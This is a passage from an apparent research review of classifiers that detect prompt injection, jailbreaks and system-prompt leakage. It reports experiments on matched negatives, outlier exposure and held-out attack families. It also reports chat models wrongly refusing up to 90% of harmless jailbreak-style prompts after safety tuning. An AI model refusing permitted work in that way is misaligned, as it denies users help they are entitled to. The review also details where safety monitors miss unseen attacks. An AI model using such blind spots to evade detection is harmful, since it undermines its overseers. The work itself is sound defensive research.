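The effect on false alarms is more certain. At the same kind of threshold, matched negatives reduced the share of look-alikes flagged by the new classifier from 44% to 2%. In simulated traffic where 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the system sent 21,000 outputs per million for a slower second check, down from 45,000, and caught at least as many attacks.

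Part of this performance may come from the probe recognising the attacker's bank account or email address, because AgentDojo reuses the same one within an application. Only tests with new accounts or addresses could show how much this helped.

### Why twins and look-alikes have different effects

Kale and Vishwanath also added each kind of example separately, using the same classifier and reading the same layer. The first two columns show false alarms in familiar applications at a threshold of 0.5. The last two show detection in applications absent from training, using the threshold from the training applications for successful attacks and 0.5 for unformatted attacks.

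| Added to the standard data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Successful attacks caught, new applications | Unformatted attacks flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 76% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 86% | 83% |
| All moments from clean runs | 26% | 91% | 97% | 77% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 91% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 74% | 60% |
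| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 78% | 56% |
| Everything, including unformatted attacks | 17% | 11% | 82% | 58% |

Twins mainly stopped the probe from relying on position in the conversation. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less, so the benefit came largely from matching the moments. Look-alikes mainly stopped the probe from relying on the attackers' formatting, and halved false alarms on harmless instructions. Only twins and look-alikes together reduced both kinds of false alarm to low levels.

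In new applications, training on twins raised the share of successful attacks caught from 76% to 91%, and adding all moments from clean runs raised it to 97%. Training on look-alikes left the share almost unchanged, from 76% to 74%, and using both removed most of the gain from twins. Look-alikes also caused most of the fall in detection of unformatted attacks.

A likely reason is that twins contain nothing written by an attacker, so they can teach the probe to ignore the position in the conversation without making any part of the attack look harmless. Look-alikes contain most of an attack but not its request. Training on them stops the probe from using formatting as a clue, so it has to detect the request itself, which may be harder in an unfamiliar application.

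Some of the gain behind the 97% figure could come from flagging more text overall. The threshold came from the training applications, and Kale and Vishwanath don't report how many ordinary outputs each version flagged in the new ones. Better ranking explains at least part of the gain, because clean runs also raised the AUROC for attacks against their twins from 0.90 to 0.94.

Training on look-alikes in one format may not prevent false alarms in others. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats that attackers use. In familiar applications, the new classifier flagged 92% of these notices when trained without look-alikes and 49% when trained with them. In the format used for the training look-alikes, the classifier trained with them flagged 11%. The other two formats had appeared only in attacks during training, so Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every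 format.

### Attacks caught in new applications

To test detection in new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two applications and tested on the other two. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe with matched negatives had an even lower false-alarm rate than in familiar applications. It flagged 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe. But it flagged only 58% of unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe and 89% for the new classifier with standard data.

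The effect on successful attacks depends on which data are used to set the threshold. The researchers also tried setting it so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary outputs in the application where they tested the probe. This requires some harmless traffic from the new application, but no examples of attacks.

| Successful attacks caught | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched negatives |
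|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications, threshold from training applications | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| Familiar applications, threshold from the application's own traffic | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| New applications, threshold from training applications | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| New applications, threshold from the application's own traffic | 87% | 82% | 74% |

Matched negatives raised the new classifier's recall on successful attacks from 69% to 82% when its threshold came from the training applications. When the threshold came from the new application's own traffic, they lowered recall from 82% to 74%, while second checks fell from 26,000 to 21,000 per million.

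A text filter showed the same pattern, so the loss of recall is not specific to probes. Kale and Vishwanath trained the filter on the words in the latest tool output, without using the language model's activations. In new applications, matched negatives raised its recall from 33% to 38% with a threshold set on the training applications, but lowered it from 99% to 87% with a threshold set on the new application's traffic.

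The researchers explain that a threshold that flags only 1% of ordinary outputs is already higher than most clean twins' scores. Most successful attacks still score above that threshold, even with the standard probe. The shortcut therefore causes few of the allowed false alarms, so removing it does little to help catch more attacks.

Near-misses may be more common in real traffic than in AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many second checks would be needed if half of all ordinary outputs contained a harmless instruction. In new applications, with thresholds set on those applications' original traffic, the new classifier would send 69,000 outputs per million for a second check if trained without matched negatives and 45,000 if trained with them. An operator with a fixed budget could therefore lower the threshold for the classifier trained with matched negatives, but the researchers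 did not calculate how many more attacks it would then catch.

The results also varied between models. For each probe, the researchers found the threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins in new applications and measured the share of attacks it caught. Matched negatives raised this share from 49% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it from 62% to 54% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. For Qwen3.5-9B, both versions of the probe were weak, catching 26% and 31% of attacks. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

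Some of these misses matter less because the agent ignored the attacks anyway. For four of the six models, the agent had carried out far fewer of the attacks that the matched-negative probe missed than of those the probe caught, and it had ignored most of the missed ones. A new version of the agent might carry out attacks that this one ignored, so an operator can't safely treat them as harmless.

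### Harmless prompts written like jailbreaks

Developers of guard models also use harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard on 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts of this kind. They made them by rewriting direct harmful and harmless prompts with tactics drawn at random from a collection of real jailbreak attempts. The same tactics therefore appear in nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as in HaloGuard's training data.

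Rao and colleagues report that every component of the training data was critical to the guard's performance, and that using the guard as a filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. But the harmful and harmless jailbreak-style prompts belong to the same component, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones. No one appears to have published an ablation that removes only the harmless prompts and measures the change in recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

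*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, for chat models. The researchers trained two small Llama models to refuse harmful requests, without a separate classifier. They generated 64 replies to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, produced harmful replies. They then trained each model to give safe replies to the hardest half of these prompts. In a second version, they alternated the same prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts paired with helpful replies.

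| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 8B, harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Llama 8B, harmful and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3B, harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3B, harmful and harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% |

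Training only on harmful prompts made both models refuse most prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding harmless prompts partly corrected this, but more jailbreaks succeeded. For the 8B model, the jailbreak success rate rose by 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the fall in wrongful refusals but more than doubled the number of successful jailbreaks.

The trade-off between wrongful refusals and jailbreak success was larger when the researchers used a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half. For the 8B model, adding harmless prompts reduced wrongful refusals from 78.6% to 30.0% and raised jailbreak success from 3.1% to 7.9%. For the 3B model, wrongful refusals fell from 91.4% to 52.4% and jailbreak success rose from 0.9% to 6.8%.

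The extra successful attacks were mostly disguised requests. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful prompts, attack success rates stayed at or below 1.7% in every version trained on harmful prompts. Refusals of plain harmless prompts also fell, from 32–55% to 14–19%. This fits the idea that near-misses mainly weaken the response to attacks that resemble them, while some of the reduction in false alarms carries over to ordinary text.

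Each mixed version allowed more jailbreaks than the corresponding version trained only on harmful prompts, so Gupta and colleagues go too far in describing the mixed versions as strictly better trade-offs. The better choice depends on how an operator weighs a successful jailbreak against a wrongful refusal.

These results are only indirect evidence about classifiers because they come from chat models. The models had no separate refusal threshold for the researchers to reset after training, so the experiment resembles a comparison at a fixed threshold.

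### Comparing the results

The table's figures for Kale and Vishwanath compare the same classifier trained with and without matched negatives. "Budget" means the researchers chose each threshold to limit false alarms on a particular set of harmless text.

| Study | Near-misses used | Change in misses | Change in false alarms | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim, DeBERTa-v3 | 419 handwritten prompts | Not reported; at most about 1 point on familiar data | Handwritten: 48.1% to 0.1%; public: 31.4% to 31.0% | Threshold |
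| Hashmi and colleagues, text detector | NotInject | Not reported; BIPIA F1 fell from 0.770 to 0.730 | NotInject: 65.2% to 0.6% | Neither; threshold chosen for best F1 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, full system | NotInject | Not reported; average F1 rose from 0.038 to 0.451 | NotInject: 5.3% to 0% | Budget on NotInject |
| Kale and Vishwanath, familiar applications | Twins and look-alikes | Successful attacks: 9% to 5% | Look-alikes: 44% to 2% | Budget on training applications |
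| Kale and Vishwanath, new applications | Twins and look-alikes | Successful attacks: 31% to 18% | Look-alikes: 29% to 12% | Budget on training applications |
| Kale and Vishwanath, new applications | Twins and look-alikes | Successful attacks: 18% to 26% | Second checks per million: 26,000 to 21,000 | Budget on the new application |
| Kale and Vishwanath, new applications | Twins and look-alikes | Unformatted attacks: 11% to 42% | Look-alikes: 81% to 10% | Threshold |
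| Gupta and colleagues, chat models | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts | Successful jailbreaks: up 2 to 6 points | Wrongful refusals: down 22 to 49 points | No adjustable threshold |

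## What happens when a classifier is trained on only some kinds of outlier?

The experiments in the previous section changed the harmless half of the training data. The unsafe half has gaps too, because a developer can only collect kinds of attack that someone has already thought of. To test the effect of such gaps, researchers who study outlier detection train a detector on familiar data and some kinds of outlier, then measure how well it recognises other kinds. An outlier here is any example from outside the familiar data. A miss is an outlier that the detector accepts, and a false alarm is a familiar example that it flags.

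Training a detector on a broad collection of outliers usually helps it recognise new ones, but training it on a single narrow kind can make it miss outliers it would have caught if it had been trained on none.

### Outlier exposure

A classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics has to assign one of those topics to every text, even a restaurant review. A simple detector flags a text as an outlier if the classifier's highest topic probability is low. This often fails, because neural networks can assign very high probabilities to their predictions on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

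Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training the classifier to be unsure about outliers. If f_c(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and there are K classes, the loss is

L = E[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′)]

where E means an average over examples and the sum runs over the classes.

- The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on a familiar text x whose correct class is y.
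- The second term applies to an outlier x′. It is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K.
- The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and his co-authors used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

With 20 topics, the second term is about 3.0 when the classifier divides its probability evenly among them. It rises to about 5.0 if the classifier gives one topic 90% and splits the rest equally. Training therefore penalises confidence on outliers, which is meant to make the classifier less confident about unseen kinds of outlier too.

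Testing this requires training outliers that do not overlap with the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used separate datasets for the two and removed any images that appeared in both. They also chose λ using a third group of outliers, to avoid tuning the method to the test outliers.

For text, the training outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The test outliers came from ten other sources, including restaurant reviews, emails, blogs and image captions. The researchers trained small neural networks on three tasks and measured how many familiar texts each detector flagged with its threshold set to catch 90% of the outliers.

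| Familiar text | False alarms, before | False alarms, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions, 50 types | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are large improvements in detecting outliers from sources absent from training. The method also worked on language models, which the researchers trained to spread their probability evenly over possible next words on outliers. The false alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicts words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicts characters.

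However, the test outliers were new only in a limited sense. Wikipedia articles, emails and restaurant reviews are all ordinary English prose, and their writers weren't trying to imitate a newsgroup post. One source of outliers for the film-review classifier was a different collection of film reviews, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise where a text came from.

Outlier exposure helped much less with outliers that closely resembled the familiar data. For a classifier of photographs in 100 categories, it raised the average AUROC from 0.731 to 0.879, but on CIFAR-10, a similar collection of photographs with different categories, the AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the AUROC on 69 other kinds of scene rose only from 0.615 to 0.631.

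### A "none of the above" class

A developer can instead add a background class, an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others, and put the training outliers in it. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than their own method. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the two methods using the same network, data and training schedule, and found little difference.

The researchers measured the share of outliers that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar images (a 5% false-positive rate). Averaged over five combinations of familiar images and training outliers, an ordinary classifier missed 60.8%. A classifier trained with outlier exposure missed 19.5%, and one with a background class missed 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on how they calculated the score.

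The theory explains why the results are so close. With unlimited data, a classifier with a background class gives that class the probability 1 − p(familiar|x). A classifier trained with outlier exposure gives each familiar class y the probability

p(familiar|x) · p(y|x, familiar) + (1/K) · [1 − p(familiar|x)]

Both therefore depend on p(familiar|x), the probability that the image came from the familiar data rather than from the training outliers. The highest class probability also depends on how clearly the image belongs to one class.

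This second source of information can matter when the outliers are new. Suppose there are ten classes and two images each have p(familiar|x) = 0.9. If familiar, the first image has a 0.95 probability of being a ship, while the second image's most likely class has a probability of only 0.3. The background class has a probability of 0.1 for both images, so it can't be used to distinguish them. After outlier exposure, their highest class probabilities are 0.87 and 0.28, so the detector can flag the second image.

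In one comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained detectors for CIFAR-10 using a broad collection of photographs as outliers. One score, the background probability, relied entirely on these outliers. It missed 72% of similar photographs from other categories, while an ordinary classifier missed 60% and outlier exposure missed 54%. On pictures of house numbers, the background probability did better than outlier exposure, missing 2% compared with 10%.

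### Adding one kind of labelled anomaly

In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested the narrowest case by comparing detectors trained only on normal data with detectors that also learned from one labelled class of anomaly. They set each detector's threshold to allow a 5% false-positive rate, so the comparison shows how learning from that class affected misses.

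One experiment used small pictures of clothing, with tops as the normal class. The researchers trained each detector on 6,000 tops, and for some detectors added 600 pictures of another garment. They measured recall separately on every other class. The table gives averages over 100 runs for Deep SVDD, a detector trained on normal data alone, and Deep SAD, a version that can also learn from labelled anomalies. The last column comes from a further experiment in which the labelled anomalies were half shirts and half sneakers.

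| Recall on | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, shirts and sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

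Training on shirts, which look very similar to tops, taught the detector to recognise pullovers and coats as well, but its recall on boots fell from 92% to 29%. Training on sneakers, which look quite different from tops, greatly improved recall on sandals and bags and hardly changed it on other clothes.

Training on shirts made the detector much worse at recognising several of the eight other classes. Mean recall across those eight still rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would have hidden the harm.

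The same pattern appeared in recordings of mobile-phone radio signals, where the anomalies were four kinds of misuse. Two kinds used a narrow band of frequencies and looked similar to normal signals, while the other two used a wide band and looked very different.

| Recall on | Normal signals only | Plus one narrowband kind | Plus one wideband kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, used in the middle column's training | 3% | 99% | 6% |
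| Other narrowband | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, used in the last column's training | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Other wideband | 99% | 38% | 100% |

The losses on wideband misuse were 61 percentage points for one kind and 49 for the other, though Ye and colleagues describe them as over 50%. Training on a wideband kind caused no such losses but helped little, because the original detector already caught nearly all wideband misuse and the new one still missed nearly all the narrowband kind.

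The researchers compared four pairs of methods on these two datasets and on satellite images of soil, and report similar trends throughout, though the size of the effect varied. One method that learns to reconstruct normal images had a recall of 98% on boots when trained on tops alone and 90% after training on shirts, a much smaller fall than Deep SAD's.

### How learning about one anomaly can hide another

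The design of Deep SAD suggests why the similar anomalies changed so much. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal examples close to a fixed point, and scores each new example by its distance from that point. Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point. Each one adds roughly 1/d to the loss, where d is its squared distance from the point, so an anomaly with d = 0.1 adds 10 and one with d = 10 adds 0.1.

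The original detector caught more than half of the sneakers, so they were probably already far from the point. They would then have added little to the loss and changed the network little. Shirts were close to the point, so training had to find features that separate them from tops, such as details of the collar or sleeves. Boots have no collar or sleeves, and nothing in the training data kept them far from the point as the network changed. The experiment did not test this explanation, but Ye and colleagues also suggest that anomalies similar to normal data cause larger changes in the scores.

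A moderate change in scores can cause a large loss of recall. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, recall at a false-positive rate of 5% is

recall = Φ[(μ_a − μ_n − 1.645σ_n)/σ_a]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, a and n stand for anomalies and normal examples, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose both standard deviations are 1. If the average anomaly scores 4 points above the average normal example, recall is 99%. If training reduces that gap to 1.5 points, recall falls to 44%. The AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.86, so it would make the loss look much less serious to an operator with a fixed budget.

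Ye and colleagues also prove how much test data is enough to measure such a change reliably. The number of examples grows with 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the data and ε is the acceptable error. If anomalies are ten times rarer, the bound is about 100 times larger. The theorem doesn't predict which anomalies a detector will start to miss, and applying it requires examples of those anomalies.

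### What theory can promise about new outliers

A short calculation shows why a general promise is impossible. Let q be the distribution of the training outliers and t the distribution of new ones, and let R be the set of inputs that the detector flags. The detector's recall is q(R) on the training kind and t(R) on the new kind. The total variation distance d(q, t) is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and t give to any one set. It follows that

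t(R) ≥ q(R) − d(q, t)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. A detector that catches 95% of the training outliers must catch at least 75% of new ones if the distance is 0.2. If the distance is 1, recall on the new kind could be anything.

Breadth can be treated in a similar way. Suppose the training outliers are a mixture, and a share w of them has the same distribution as the kind that the detector later meets. All the misses on that kind are then part of the misses on the mixture, so

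miss rate on that kind ≤ miss rate on the mixture / w

If a detector misses 1% of a mixture of outliers and one kind makes up a tenth of the mixture, the detector misses at most 10% of that kind. If the kind makes up only a hundredth, the detector might miss all of it. Kinds in the mixture are not strictly new, but a broader mixture is more likely to contain something close to the next new kind.

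Both results also apply when the detector takes features as input instead of raw text. Two attacks may have no words in common, but if a language model represents them in nearly the same way, they are close together in the features a probe uses, and training the probe on one should help it detect the other.

### Why a few outliers are sometimes enough

Some results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a few example outliers are exceptionally informative on common image benchmarks. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that relatively few random images are enough to do well on a benchmark built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even one well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793.

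However, even a small number of outliers can be varied. Random photographs may show food, buildings, animals or machinery, and the test outliers in these benchmarks are much the same sort of photograph. Ye and colleagues used more outliers, 600, but all of them were shirts.

Other experiments also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues usually used only about 1% of a collection of 80 million images, and cutting that sample to 50,000 images made almost no difference. When they limited the outliers to ten categories of photograph, their CIFAR-10 detector had an average AUPR of 78.5%. (AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises what share of flags are correct at each level of recall.) The average rose to 85.1% with 30 categories, but adding more barely helped, and with 50 it was 85.3%.

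*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) compared broad and narrow outliers in a test on coloured digits. Normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour. A detector that used handwritten letters in seven colours as outliers had an AUROC of 0.98. The same kind of classifier trained on real anomalies, but only blue ones, had an AUROC of 0.75. The letters were more useful because they varied in both shape and colour, even though they were not examples of the anomalies in the test.

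Liznerski and colleagues then trained an image generator to alter anomalies until the detector classified them as normal. With the letter-trained detector, the generator turned anomalies red or changed them into the digit one, and both changes fit the definition of normal. With the blue-trained detector, it produced sensible changes only for blue anomalies. The researchers conclude that this detector had learned to treat blue as anomalous. They tested only one definition of normal, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

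Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar contrast with outlier exposure. The table gives the share of outliers that detectors for CIFAR-10 missed at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Test outliers | Trained with varied photographs | Trained with house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 10% | 0.03% |
| Classrooms | 0% | 54% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 77% |
| Random noise | 0% | 92% |
| Similar photographs | 54% | 61% |

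The detector trained with house numbers recognised them almost perfectly but missed most other outliers. Any other training differences between the two versions are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Distance from the familiar data

However varied the training outliers are, their closeness to the familiar data also matters. Ye and colleagues found that labelled anomalies close to normal data can do more harm, but a classifier learns very little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they edited the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar text, because the network could otherwise tell the two apart by superficial differences. Bitterwolf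 and colleagues warn that even resizing the two sets of training images by different methods can let a detector separate them perfectly without learning anything useful.

It therefore helps if varied outliers share the format and style of familiar data, because this removes shortcuts. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were hard to distinguish, their detector improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on easy ones such as noise. Training on shirts had a similar but stronger negative effect on boots.

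Training on more than one kind of anomaly can reduce that loss. In the clothing experiment, seven classes never appeared in any detector's training. Average recall on these classes was 35% when the detector trained on tops only, 44% after adding shirts, 50% after adding sneakers and 66% after adding both. Recall on boots recovered to 95%, but the detector still missed almost all trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers.

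### Pre-trained features

Features learned from a much larger dataset may reduce the need for outliers. According to *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, a detector needs no training images if it uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP already represents many kinds of object differently, so the detector doesn't have to learn those differences from a narrow set of outliers.

The experiments that found the most harm used small networks without pre-training, so a guard built on a large language model might suffer less. But none of these studies trained the same detector on the same narrow outliers with and without pre-trained features, so the benefit of pre-training for narrow training sets is still a guess. A large model can also learn a shortcut. For example, prompt-injection detectors built on pre-trained language models learned to rely on trigger words.

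### How far this applies to unsafe text

In these studies, the labelled outliers correspond to known attacks and the new outliers correspond to unseen ones. Nothing corresponds to a harmless near-miss, so the fall in recall on boots suggests a risk in training on too few kinds of attack, but isn't evidence about leaving out near-misses.

Some of the argument applies directly to text. The two bounds hold for any kind of data, and with any kind of data a fixed limit on false alarms can turn a moderate change in scores into many more misses. The experiments also disprove the claim that adding correctly labelled attacks can never make a detector worse at catching others. A developer who reports only average recall could overlook a large loss on one attack family, just as the loss on boots was not visible in the average over garments.

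The size of the effect on text can only be estimated by analogy. Ye and colleagues measured similarity by comparing pixels or signal values, which has no obvious equivalent for attack families. It isn't clear whether a classifier would treat two attacks as more alike if they shared only a disguise or only a request. The closest counterpart to shirts is probably subtle attacks in ordinary language, and the closest counterpart to sneakers is probably attacks full of strange characters. If so, training only on subtle attacks could weaken detection of strange ones. No one appears to have tested this by comparing a guard with a detector trained only on harmless text, one attack family at a time and at the same false-positive rate.

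Text classifiers may also have less recall to lose. The radio detector caught 99% of wideband misuse before it saw any labelled anomalies, but detectors fitted only to harmless text are usually much weaker. A classifier trained on a few attack families could therefore miss many new attacks and still outperform them.

The outlier-exposure results on text use the same kind of data as a harmful-content classifier, but the task was easier because the outliers differed from familiar text in source and usually in subject, unlike attacks that imitate harmless messages. The results on similar photographs may be a better guide to such attacks, and broad outliers helped much less there. Outlier exposure also relies partly on how clearly an example belongs to one familiar class. A classifier with a single harmless class lacks this information, although a developer could provide it by dividing harmless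 text into topics.

Near-misses might still indirectly affect how well a classifier detects unseen attacks. Adding them moves the harmless class closer to the known attacks, which makes the training problem more like separating tops from shirts. The classifier then has to rely on finer differences that may not be present in other attack families. This would fit Kale and Vishwanath's finding that training on look-alikes reduced detection of unformatted attacks in new applications. But Ye and colleagues changed only the anomalies, so their experiment doesn't show whether adding near-misses to the normal class would have this effect.

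## How well are attack types detected that were left out of training?

In the most favourable tests, classifiers catch more than 90% of attacks from a family left out of their training data. They catch a much smaller share when the left-out attacks differ more from those in training, when the text comes from a new source, or when the operator allows few false alarms.

### How the test works

A leave-one-family-out test has four steps.

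1. The researcher removes every example of one attack family from the training data, then trains the classifier on the other attacks and all the harmless text.
2. The researcher sets the threshold without using the removed family, for example at the score that flags 1% of a separate set of harmless text.
3. The researcher measures recall on the removed family.
4. The researcher repeats this for each family, with the same harmless text every time.

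Some families are hard to detect even when the classifier has trained on them, so the test also needs a comparison:

cost of leaving out family k = recall on k when training includes k − recall on k when it does not

If recall on an attack family is 92% when the family is left out of training and 93% when it is included, leaving it out lowered recall by only one percentage point. The harmless data has to stay the same in both cases because changing it could also change recall. The classifier's threshold has to be chosen without using the removed family, because an operator facing a new kind of attack has no examples of it.

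A random split sets aside randomly chosen examples for testing, so most attack families appear in both the training and test sets. High recall then shows that the classifier recognises new examples of families it was trained on. This is also true when recall is reported by type. Shire and Kim's detectors caught at least 95.8% of each of six types of injection, but this is evidence about unseen types only if those types were left out of training.

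A leave-one-dataset-out test excludes all data from one source from training, then tests the classifier on it. This resembles moving a classifier to a new application. But datasets differ in format, length and subject as well as in their attacks, so the test can't show which difference caused a miss. The same attack family may also remain in training through another dataset.

All these tests use fixed collections of attacks, so recall would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

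### Jailbreaks of an unseen type

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish about 1,500 English jailbreaks from 13,735 other prompts. Over 30 random splits, the classifier had an average recall of 98.3% and an AUROC of 0.997. They then ran a leave-one-family-out test, leaving one type of jailbreak out of training at a time.

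| Type left out | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 0.99 | 96% |
| Superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 92% |

The classifier still caught nearly everything. However, the three types in the middle of the table belong to one group, which the researchers call privilege escalation. They attribute the near-perfect results to the fact that when they left out one of these types, the other two stayed in training.

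The classifier missed ethical appeals most often, and Hawkins and colleagues consider these the most distinct type. They conclude that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one type, and their table of labelled prompts lists only 10 examples of it. The random-split result covers all types together, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would catch more than 92% of ethical appeals if it were trained on some.

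The test may also have been easier than it looks. Most of the jailbreaks had no type label, so the researchers assigned one using a set of classifiers. The classifiers were only a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of the left-out type probably stayed in training under another label. One prompt can also belong to several types.

Jailbreaks of different types also shared words. The researchers found that jailbreaks tended to mention OpenAI by name, perhaps because they discuss the company's rules. A classifier could use such words to recognise an unfamiliar type of jailbreak, but not one that avoided them. Testing the classifier on harmless prompts about OpenAI's rules would show how much it relies on these words. Hawkins and colleagues describe their harmless prompts as genuine uses, not as near-misses, and drew them from the same pool each time.

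### Attack families that share a pattern

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report even better results in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. The attacks in this study try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The researchers left each of four published attack methods out of training in turn. Average recall on the omitted method was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

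The AdvGuard system looks for attacks across the queries in a session, not only in the text of a single prompt. It turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and links the query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Repeated attempts to get the same information produce a growing network of linked queries. A classifier then decides whether the network looks like an attack, using the strength and pattern of the links but not the words of the queries.

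This design removes most of the differences between the four methods. They write their queries in different ways, but all of them can produce a long series of similar queries. The classifier receives only features that the training attacks share with the attacks left out, so the distance between the two groups in the bound on recall for new outliers is small.

The result therefore shows that a pattern of repeated attempts can be recognised however the attacker generates them. It is much weaker evidence about a classifier that reads one message at a time. When Nayan and colleagues used only the part of AdvGuard that scores individual prompts, it caught 69% of attack queries mixed into ordinary conversations.

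The lack of false alarms is also only limited evidence of a low false-positive rate. Each test used about 1,000 harmless networks, and a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The researchers don't name the source of the harmless prompts or mention near-misses when describing the test. A near-miss for this system would be a user repeatedly revising the same paragraph or piece of code, which the researchers acknowledge can also produce large networks. In a separate test on three collections of multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard's false-positive rate was between 1.3% and 3.4%.

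### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well classifiers detect malicious prompts from datasets left out of training. He trained linear probes on the activations of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, it fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

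Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy when the training data did and didn't include the same source. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Both | 94.5% | 69.1% |
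| Qualifire | Both | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Both | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Both | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it is the same as recall. The probe missed 0.5% of those attacks when it had trained on Mosscap and 20.6% when it had not. The Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false positive, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when they were left out of training.

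Part of the reason is that six of the datasets used in the test contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so the source of a prompt in those datasets determined its label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the same activations 89% of the time. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the source changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by less than two percentage points.

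Some of the fall in overall AUROC could come from differences in scale between the probes' scores, because it combines scores from 17 probes, each trained with a different dataset left out. The recall figures use a threshold of 0.5, not a fixed false-positive rate.

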